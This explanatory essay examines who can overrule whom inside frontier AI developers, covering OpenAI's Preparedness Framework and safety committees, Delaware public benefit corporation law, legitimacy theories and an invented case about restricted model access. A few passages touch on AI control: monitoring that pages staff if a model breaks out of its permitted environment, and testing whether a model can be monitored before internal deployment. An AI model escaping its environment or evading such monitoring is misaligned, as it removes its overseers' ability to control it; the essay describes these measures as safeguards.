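# Who can overrule whom inside AI companies: legitimacy and accountability of developers' internal decisions

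## What is an override decision, and who inside an AI company can make one?

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. They largely decide for themselves whether to train a new system, release it, limit who may use it or hold it back, and the people involved often disagree. An override decision occurs when one body overrules another on such a question, or when a company sets aside a commitment it has published or a demand from a public authority. Who may make one depends partly on the safety policies the companies write for themselves and partly on company law, which determines who can appoint and dismiss the people applying those policies.

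### How a disputed release travels upward

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in ten days. In the last round of tests, the safety staff find that the model is better than they expected at breaking into computer systems, and they ask for another month to learn how much better. The head of product wants to keep the date. A competitor is about to launch, and the tests so far have found nothing that clearly exceeds a safety limit. Companies settle such disputes differently, but OpenAI's published rules are a useful example because they name a decision-maker at each step.

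The safety team mostly has the power to describe. Its members choose what to measure, write up what they find, and pass it on. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), the results go into one report on the model's capabilities, and a second report covers the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain with them in place.

Both reports go to an advisory group of specialists appointed by the chief executive or a delegate. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose conditions. In the imagined dispute, it might well back the testers and recommend the extra month, but the company's leaders can decide without the group, which, in the framework's word, cannot "filibuster".

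The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on release. This person also hears from the product side and accepts, on the company's behalf, any risk that remains after safeguards. If the launch goes ahead on the original date against the specialists' advice, executives have overridden the specialists without breaking any rule.

The board of directors can reverse that decision or order a different course, but to do so in time it has to know about the dispute. If it hears of the problem a week after launch, it can withdraw the model but cannot undo what users have already done with it. In its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore gets much of its information from the people whose decision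 it may question.

Some developers have another body above the board, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity in the company. Such a body usually influences a release indirectly, by choosing the directors. The SSC, which now sits within OpenAI's nonprofit, has more direct power. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Companies do not always document this authority so clearly. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he found no explicit mandate in Anthropic's share prospectus for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

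A specialist with a veto can stop a launch alone, while one who only advises has to persuade the chief executive to stop it. In September 2026, OpenAI moved towards vetoes for training, as distinct from release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that staff should document why a run is safe before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, a second person then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent. The senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each stop the run. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

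### Four kinds of override

The imagined launch is a case of executives overruling specialists. Real cases are hard to document because the rejected advice normally stays inside the company. The nearest public example is from May 2024. PBS's *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* reports that OpenAI disbanded a team working on AI risks and that its departing co-leader, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". The quarrel was over priorities, and nobody has shown that it involved a rejected recommendation on a particular model.

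A board can overrule executives, most drastically by replacing them. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though he returned to the job less than a week later.

A company can also overrule its own published commitment. OpenAI capped investors' returns when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) cites critics who pointed out that the company's May 2025 restructuring plan contained no such cap.

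Finally, a company can act against the wishes of a government or the public, by refusing an official demand or going ahead despite wide objection. OpenAI came close when it explored ending its nonprofit's control in late 2024, but outside experts objected, and the company backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those two officials had legal power over the nonprofit's mission, but most governments have no such power over most decisions to release a model.

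### What a safety framework contains

The rules in the worked example come from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, which safeguards they require and who approves the result. The core of a framework is a set of capability thresholds, each with requirements the developer must meet. OpenAI uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at that level. A Critical capability creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have the safeguards in place during development.

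In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that the rating called for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the risk left after safeguards is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, staff must record why, and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold.

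This process is less mechanical than it looks. In both documents, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment", because a high test score does not prove that the model could do the same thing in practice. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is also a matter of judgment. In the launch dispute, both sides could cite the same policy. The testers could argue that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, and the product leaders could reply that no test has shown that this model crossed it. The framework narrows the dispute, but someone still has to settle it. The company can also change the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023.

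### Boards, duties and shares

A company's own policy is subject to company law, mostly that of Delaware, where a majority of large American companies incorporate. A board of directors is the small group legally in charge of a company. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute, in Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who manage it, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In practice, directors hire a chief executive to make the daily decisions and keep the power to dismiss them. The chief executive's authority over a release is therefore delegated by the board, which can withdraw it.

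The certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, is the founding document that a company files with the state. Founders must state the company's purpose in it, though under the Delaware Code they may simply write that the company will do anything lawful. They can also use it to move powers away from the board. (OpenAI has a statement of principles called its Charter as well, which is a different document.)

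Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit and not their own. The state's guide for lay readers, *The Delaware Way*, describes two. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put personal interests ahead of those of the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and courts generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. Under the "business judgment rule", judges will not second-guess a decision that directors without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board is therefore usually safe in court whether it delays the model for a month or launches it.

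Shareholders elect a company's directors, but the company can issue several classes of shares with different voting rights and claims on profits. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture investors typically take preferred shares and board seats, which they use to influence budgets and the hiring of executives. Anthropic has used share classes to limit investors' control. The LTBT holds a special class of shares with the power to elect a majority of the board, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. An investor can therefore own a large part of such a company and have almost no say in who runs it.

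### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against other interests. It is a middle ground between an ordinary company and a nonprofit. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), finds weaknesses in all three forms.

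| | Ordinary company | PBC | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must pursue | Stockholders' interests | A balance of stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit | The stated mission |
| Where profits can go | To stockholders | To stockholders | Back into the mission |
| Who usually chooses directors | Stockholders | Stockholders | The sitting directors |
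| Weakness, according to McDonnell and Rozenshtein | Pressure to put profit before safety | Little to stop profit from winning anyway | Trouble raising capital, and a board that answers to few people |

Section 365 of the statute, part of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate. The section contains no formula for weighing these interests. Under its safe harbour, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test that only a decision close to irrational fails.

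A Delaware court first applied these provisions in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash and agreed to a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had approved it. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot govern a PBC, because its directors must consider more than price, and dismissed the case. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the stockholders challenged only the search for a better deal and never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco argue in *Delaware Court of Chancery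 Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a PBC board that is informed, disinterested and rational should have significant protection.

The ruling concerned a loan, but the safe harbour covers any decision that requires directors to balance interests. Directors of an AI company may hold back a lucrative model for the public's sake, and stockholders will struggle to punish them for it. They may also release the model over the safety team's objections, so long as they have read the reports and have no conflict of interest. Members of the public cannot enforce the balance, since only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over it. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it has to report to the public only if its certificate or bylaws require it.

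McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore doubt that the PBC form achieves much by itself. They argue that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and that the statute will barely constrain it. They see more promise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's addition of a nonprofit or trust that chooses the directors, because this changes who holds power as well as what directors must consider. They seem right about the PBC form, but the addition raises the further question of whom the nonprofit or trust answers to.

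### Why expertise and accountability pull apart

Accountability is a relationship in which a decision-maker must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This is hard to arrange in cases like the disputed launch, because the people best able to judge the model are the few who have tested it, and most of the people the launch will affect have never heard of the model.

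Part of the problem is secrecy, some of which is justified. A full account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help attackers, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published findings for safety and to protect intellectual property. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check even simple facts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to make much public, so it is hard to know how well they are governed.

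Some override decisions also have to be made quickly. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority safety alert in time. No legislature and few boards can decide that fast, so someone present needs the authority to act before explaining the decision to others.

The main argument for leaving decisions to insiders is their expertise. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect the usual knowledge gap between regulators and companies to be even wider in AI, and they worry that people outside the field may not understand the risks or take them seriously. Governments aren't neutral either, since a state in an arms race may want the dangerous capability for itself. But while technical expertise helps a tester estimate how much a model would help an attacker, it can't determine how much of that danger people outside the company should bear in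 exchange for getting a useful product a month sooner.

The experts also work for a company that earns money by releasing models. Aprill made a similar point about the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its commercial arm, saying that with so much at stake, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Competition adds to the pressure to release, because one developer's caution achieves little if its rivals go ahead.

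Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. A stockholder who dislikes the launch can sell their shares or vote against the directors at the next election. A patient whose hospital loses its records in an attack that the model made possible has neither option. Section 365 requires the directors to balance that patient's interests, but they don't owe this duty to the patient.

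## What would make such a decision legitimate?

In the disputed launch, Delaware law would probably protect the directors whether they delayed the model or released it. The patient whose hospital later loses its records could still question the decision's legitimacy by asking why those directors should get to choose. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological or descriptive sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The public might trust a developer with popular products even if the developer doesn't deserve that trust.

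A legitimate decision can be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, a paper on the ethics of digital health, gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict in a fair trial, which people can accept as legitimate while believing that the jury got it wrong. Philosophers call this procedural legitimacy, because it comes from how someone makes a decision, whatever the result. Procedural legitimacy matters for AI releases because reasonable people can disagree about the danger beforehand and may not learn who was right for months.

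Most theories of legitimacy concern governments, which issue commands and enforce them. The idea can also apply to an AI company, even though it mostly sells software, because releasing a model that can break into hospital computer systems imposes a risk on people who never agreed to bear it. Buchanan and Keohane use a looser notion of legitimacy, designed for institutions that lack a state's powers of coercion. On their account, outsiders have a reason at least not to interfere with a legitimate institution's work, even when they dislike a particular decision. For a frontier developer, the question is then whether the public has good reason to leave override decisions with the company.

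### Participation, results and process

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to divide democratic legitimacy into two parts. Decisions have "input" legitimacy when they express what the people want, and "output" legitimacy when they serve the people's common interest. Scharpf thinks that neither is enough alone. A majority may vote to harm a minority, so voting justifies a decision only where voters care somewhat about each other's welfare. Output legitimacy requires protection against abuse, for example through individual rights and independent courts.

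Scharpf also describes how one country's policies can harm people in another who have no say in them, a problem that AI makes worse. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the German policy. A model released in California can be used, and do harm, in most of the world. Even if the United States Congress took over every release decision, a hospital patient in Lyon or Nairobi would still have no vote, so advocates of public control have to specify which public should have it.

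Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, added a third part, which *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) calls "throughput" legitimacy. It is the quality of what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. It depends on whether the process works well, whether the people running it are accountable and open about what they do, and whether it includes and consults those with an interest in the outcome. Schmidt suggests that a good result can partly make up for weak participation, but a good process rarely persuades people to accept a bad result. Schmidt also suggests that a corrupt or biased process makes people doubt everything else, including good results.

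Frontier developers have little input legitimacy, since the public does not elect their boards. They justify their authority mainly by output, saying that they build useful systems and keep the dangers low. They have the most control over throughput, the quality of their decision-making procedures. If Schmidt is right, careful procedures will not excuse a disastrous release, but a chief executive who hides a safety report could discredit even a release that turns out well.

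### A standard for institutions that no electorate controls

Buchanan and Keohane considered a similar problem with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund. These institutions make rules that affect billions of people, and no electorate controls them. The consent of member states is weak grounds for their legitimacy. Some of those states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on, and a poor country that would suffer badly outside the WTO has hardly joined it freely. Even when a democracy consents, the chain from the voter to the official may be so long that the voter's influence is nominal. A world democracy could in theory solve this, but the conditions for one do not exist.

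Their alternative, the Complex Standard, starts from the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive conditions. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get otherwise, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. An institution that falls short on one of these can keep some claim to legitimacy, especially if the alternatives are grim. Its claim grows stronger as it meets more of the conditions and meets them more fully.

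Outsiders often cannot check these conditions because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare the problem to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. Likewise, an institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. The institution must also let outsiders argue about whom it answers to. The World Bank, for instance, was highly accountable to its largest donors, but this did little for the people its lending affected. A company that answers diligently to its investors has the same defect.

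Only part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard applies to AI companies. States created the WTO by treaty, whereas founders and investors created the AI companies, and no group of democracies has given them its continuing consent. The condition about alternatives applies well. A company has a stronger claim to decide if no public body could assess a dangerous model competently, and that claim weakens as governments build the ability to do so. The used-car argument for openness has a limit. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, and they treat the presumption in its favour as strong but rebuttable. A developer can rebut it for a model's methods of breaking into computers. It is much harder to see why the specialists' recommendation, or the name of the person who approved the release, should stay secret.

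### What it takes to hold someone to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, holds that accountability requires a decision-maker, or "actor", to answer to a specific "forum", such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. Companies often describe publishing a safety report or asking the public for comments as accountability, but neither counts under this definition.

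Anyone can read a published report, but no particular body has to examine it. Public consultation happens before a decision, while accountability mostly concerns what the actor has already done. Accountability also requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is volunteering information on its own terms. These consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the body holding the actor to account need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish a government agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that can.

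By this standard, OpenAI's chief executive is accountable to the company's Safety and Security Committee for a release, because its members can ask questions and halt the release. The patient has no comparable relationship with anyone at the company. A journalist might act as a forum on the patient's behalf, but Bovens requires that the actor feel obliged to answer, and a company can often decline to comment.

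Health care offers a closer model for the reasons a company should give. Public agencies and private insurers decide which treatments to fund, and patients may suffer or die as a result. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) explains that several countries first set up commissions to write principles for these choices. The principles proved too general to settle real cases, partly because reasonable people disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that people who can't agree on principles might still agree on a fair process.

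Daniels and Sabin's *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008) sets four conditions for a legitimate decision process. Decision-makers must publish the grounds for their decisions. People with a stake in a decision must be able to agree that those grounds are relevant. New evidence or arguments must be able to change the decision, and someone must enforce these conditions. The approach influenced Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence, which helps decide what the health service pays for. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) quotes a description of the approach as arguably the dominant one in health policy.

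The condition about relevant reasons would change the argument over the launch. The head of product wants to keep the date because a competitor is about to launch. The patient has no cause to accept lost sales alone as a reason for bearing more risk, but might accept that the rival's model will create the same danger next week anyway, if the company can show that this is true. If executives had to publish their reasons, they would have to say which of the two they meant.

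Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the health model gives cost-effectiveness calculations too large a role, so that a process that looks fair can sacrifice some people's interests for the sake of a group. An AI company could do the same by publishing an honest calculation in which small benefits to a hundred million users outweigh a disaster for a few thousand patients. A fair process needs some limit on what it may do to the losers, such as Buchanan and Keohane's condition about basic rights. The fourth condition, enforcement, is also awkward for companies, because they can adopt the other three immediately but can also drop them if no one else enforces them.

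### The argument for letting the experts decide

None of these accounts says that the public should vote on each release, and there is a serious case that it should not. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the general argument for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know. It holds that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule.

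Applied to the launch, the argument starts from the claim that releasing the model next week either is or is not a serious mistake. This is hard to deny, since everyone in the dispute is trying to get the answer right. The next premise is that the model's testers know more than everyone else, which is true of the technical facts. In the debate that produced Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan adds the argument that voters hold on to appealing errors that lead to bad policy, because a false belief does almost no harm to the individual voter who holds it.

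Another premise is that experts judge better when nobody can punish them for an unwelcome answer. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled it might stimulate the economy before every election, even if this caused damage later. Politicians could similarly demand that an AI system be released early to beat a foreign rival, or banned after one alarming story.

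Democracies already let unelected specialists make some decisions. Schmidt (2010) notes that scholars often tie the European Union's output legitimacy to the performance of bodies such as the European Central Bank. If citizens can accept unelected officials setting interest rates, the argument goes, they can accept unelected specialists deciding when an AI model is safe.

The premise about pressure fits AI companies worst. A central bank's independence protects its officials from people who want a quick gain. At an AI company, many of those people are employees or board members. Independence from voters does not protect the company's testers from the head of product, so the argument supports giving power to protected specialists more than to the company.

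### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls the step from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy" and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" We let doctors treat us because they are experts, but their right to operate comes mainly from our consent.

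Estlund tests the idea that knowledge gives a right to rule by imagining a church that is right about everything, including what the law should be. If the idea were true, the church could rule over people who reasonably doubt its teaching, and most of us think it could not. In a contribution to Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund concludes that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. Objections count even when the people making them are mistaken, as long as those people are not vicious or irrational. Educated people may also be more likely to have other traits that distort moral judgement. An AI company's staff share technical training, and many also have a financial interest in the company and believe its products will do good.

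Expertise still matters on this view, because we want a procedure that tends to get things right as well as one that is fair. A coin toss is fair, but we wouldn't let one choose a country's laws. Estlund's model is the jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because evidence and cross-examination make trials more reliable than guesswork. A release procedure could have similar authority if it drew on expert testing and people outside the company could reasonably accept how it worked.

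Caplan was unpersuaded by Estlund's argument. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he wrote that "Because I know best" is a better claim than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy as well as expert rule, since reasonable people could object to any way of arranging power. *Estlund on Epistocracy* makes the narrower criticism that Estlund's objection does not block every form of the argument for expert rule.

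These replies are somewhat persuasive against Estlund's whole theory, but less so in the case of AI. The public can't examine an unreleased model, so it has to take the company's word about both the danger and the experts' ability to judge it. Technical knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk strangers should bear. The fallacy is less of a problem for a modest proposal in which specialists establish the facts, and perhaps hold a veto, while a body with a better claim to represent those at risk decides how much danger is acceptable.

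A company can also claim that its authority rests on consent, because customers accept its terms and staff choose to work there. That is a good answer to a customer who dislikes a restriction on the product, but not to the patient, who has done neither. Estlund also rejects the idea that people consent merely by receiving benefits, because nobody can consent without realising it. So the company can't argue that the patient consented by benefiting from their hospital's use of AI.

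Ownership is another answer. The company built the model and no one else has a claim to it, so the company may choose not to release it. This is a fairly good argument for withholding a model but a poor one for releasing it, because owning something, such as a car, doesn't give the owner a right to endanger other people with it.

The company could instead claim that elected legislators delegated the decision to it, but that claim is weak. Delaware's legislature gave directors the power to manage companies, and no law forbids most releases. But a general power to run a business gives little authority to accept a risk of mass harm, and legislators have not delegated a decision they never considered. Delaware's voters are also a tiny share of the people who would bear the risk.

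The need for speed in an emergency can also justify a company's deciding alone. It justifies stopping much better than going ahead, because the company can usually resume a halted run but can't undo the effects of a release. The justification lasts only until there is time to consult others.

### What a company can copy from an independent agency

The central bank is the strongest precedent for expert discretion, but its independence comes with conditions. Congress created the Federal Reserve and set its goals, including stable prices and maximum employment. As Caputo described it in 2024, its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and it funds its work with interest on government securities. It publishes minutes of its rate decisions, and its chair testifies before Congress. Courts rarely intervene in interest rate decisions, but they review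 many decisions by other agencies and can strike down arbitrary ones.

| | Independent agency | AI company's board or safety committee | Can a company copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A law with stated goals | A charter or policy that the company writes | No |
| Terms | Long, fixed and often staggered | Set by the company | Yes |
| Removal | Often only for cause | Usually at the discretion of whoever holds the votes or makes the appointments | Yes, for safety reviewers and some directors |
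| Money | Public funds or protected income | The company's revenue and investment | Partly, through a reserve fund |
| Reasons | Published for major decisions | Published where the law requires it or the company chooses | Yes |
| Outside review | Legislators and, for many decisions, courts | Mainly stockholders' lawsuits | Partly, through a contract with an outside reviewer |

Caputo argues that companies should adopt these protections inside the firm as well as on the board. At the time, OpenAI's board relied on the findings of a specialist advisory group whose members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal by the leaders who had appointed them. Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments, that reviewers be protected from removal, and that a separate fund pay for their work whether or not the company grows.

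These changes would have drawbacks. Reviewers who are hard to fire may be slow or stubborn, and money spent on them can't be spent on useful products. Caputo also noted that American law had been turning against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about the president's power to fire the head of a consumer finance agency. The precedent for expert discretion is therefore in dispute. But protected reviewers may matter more in a company than in a government, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's executives must also serve its stockholders.

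A company cannot copy the source of an agency's authority. An AI company can usually amend its own policy, whereas the Federal Reserve cannot rewrite the law that sets its goals. The company can make amendment difficult by writing a rule into its certificate of incorporation or signing a contract with an outsider, but it still chooses the rule and the outsider. It also cannot create a court where any injured person can bring a case. Caputo therefore treats internal independence as an addition to regulation and considers democratic oversight the better way to protect the public.

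### Five questions for an override decision

The theories disagree about how much weight to give voters, experts and results. They still suggest five questions that anyone can ask about a particular decision:

1. Who gave the decider this power, and did they have the right to give it?
2. Did the decider understand the matter, and did anyone involved stand to gain from the answer?
3. Did the decider publish the reasons?
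4. Could the people whom the decision affects challenge it and get it changed?
5. Could anyone impose consequences on the decider for a bad decision?

Some AI developers have limited models to selected users. Suppose a developer called Halden trains a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Instead of releasing it to the public, Halden gives access to 40 firms so they can repair their systems before attackers can find the same flaws. Halden's safety team recommends 25 of these firms, all of which run critical systems or write software that many others use. The chief executive adds the other 15, including nine of Halden's largest customers. Halden refuses a regional hospital group's request for access.

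The chief executive has the legal power to make this decision, because the board delegated it and Halden owns the model. That is a reasonably good justification for withholding the model from the public. But choosing which hospitals and banks get protection first is closer to a public function, like deciding who receives a scarce vaccine, and no public body asked Halden to do it.

On competence, Halden's testers know more than anyone about what the model can do, but much less about which hospitals run old software and how long repairs would take. The larger problem is that the chief executive overrode the safety team's list to add customers. Those customers may well need protection, but the chief executive also benefits from keeping them happy, while the safety team had less to gain from its choices.

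Halden announced that it had chosen "trusted partners", but it gave no criteria and did not mention the safety team's shorter list. Halden has good reason to keep the software flaws secret until firms have fixed them, but it could publish its criteria without revealing any flaw. The hospital group could then see whether it had met them.

The hospital group can write to Halden again, but nobody there has to reconsider. Halden could easily fix this by letting the group appeal to two or three people who had no part in the first decision. They would have to answer within days, because attackers may soon find the same flaws. A small clinic that doesn't know it runs the vulnerable software still couldn't appeal, so a public health agency or a trade association would have to do so on its behalf.

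The board could dismiss the chief executive, and some customers could leave, but all of them have reason to be pleased if the restricted release makes money. The hospital group has no vote and no contract with Halden, and it would struggle to prove in court that a company owed it access to a product. Unless a regulator or legislature has power over the decision, the people most likely to suffer from it cannot impose any direct consequences.

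Halden may still have made the right choice. A public release could have armed thousands of attackers, and keeping the model entirely to itself would have left everyone's systems unrepaired. If no government body could have drawn up a better list in time, Halden also had a fair claim to draw up the first one. It would have a much weaker claim to keep control of the list six months later, after a public agency had offered to take over.

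## Who decides at OpenAI when safety and release conflict?

OpenAI is less free to change its procedures than the invented company Halden, which could do so at any time. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would keep the power to stop a release that the chief executive has approved. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. OpenAI has published little else about how the committee works. Most directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control.

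### From the specialists to the chief executive

The advisory group that backed the testers in the disputed launch is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Preparedness Framework describes it as a cross-functional group of the company's own leaders. The SAG recommends safeguards and approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

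The framework leaves insiders the most discretion over the most dangerous models. It sets the standard that safeguards must meet for models with High capabilities, but has no such standard for models with Critical capabilities and instead requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has written one. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, the company rated its Astra model Critical without first updating the framework. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra, but its staff had to devise the standard while judging whether the model met it.

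The framework also dates from April 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring, so it does not mention the company's second board or the SSC's current powers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to rewrite the framework, but it does not appear to have done so.

Staff had gained some power to interrupt training even before OpenAI proposed its September vetoes over it. Under rules announced in August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have broken out of its permitted environment. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas in the disputed launch the testers had to persuade the chief executive to wait.

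OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November 18, 2026, applies a similar idea to every stage of a model's development and deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the three stages. OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation during research. Employees then use it for real work during internal deployment, and customers use it during external deployment. Before the model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

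The statement also introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that it is safe to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use them. In September, OpenAI had called them an "aspirational north star" because it was hard to make them equally rigorous for AI, whose behaviour changes unpredictably as it becomes more capable.

The review before internal deployment may matter as much as the one before release. Employees can connect the model to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a model that misbehaves could do serious damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model behaves as intended, and how easily staff can monitor it, before taking it out of isolation.

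The chief executive still appears to have the final decision on release. 日本時事新聞 describes the statement as allowing the SAG to review decisions at each stage, with the SSC overseeing them. A day after OpenAI published the statement, Stokel-Walker still described the release decision as belonging to Sam Altman or someone Altman designates. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident to the public, and the SAG makes the final decision if staff disagree.

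### What the nonprofit kept in the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit managed directly. The arm's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

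This made it harder to raise money. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed away because of the company's governance. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation (PBC) should run the business while the nonprofit concentrated on charity in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general accepted a different arrangement, which took effect on October 28, 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the three structures:

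| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of directors |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
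| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap on investors' returns | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to further shares |

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission but much better than the original proposal. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, no longer manages the business. On matters other than safety and security, such as lobbying, the company's directors can weigh the mission against stockholders' returns, like the directors of any other public benefit corporation. How much protection the public keeps therefore depends on how far the Foundation's power over safety extends and whether the Foundation uses it.

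### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

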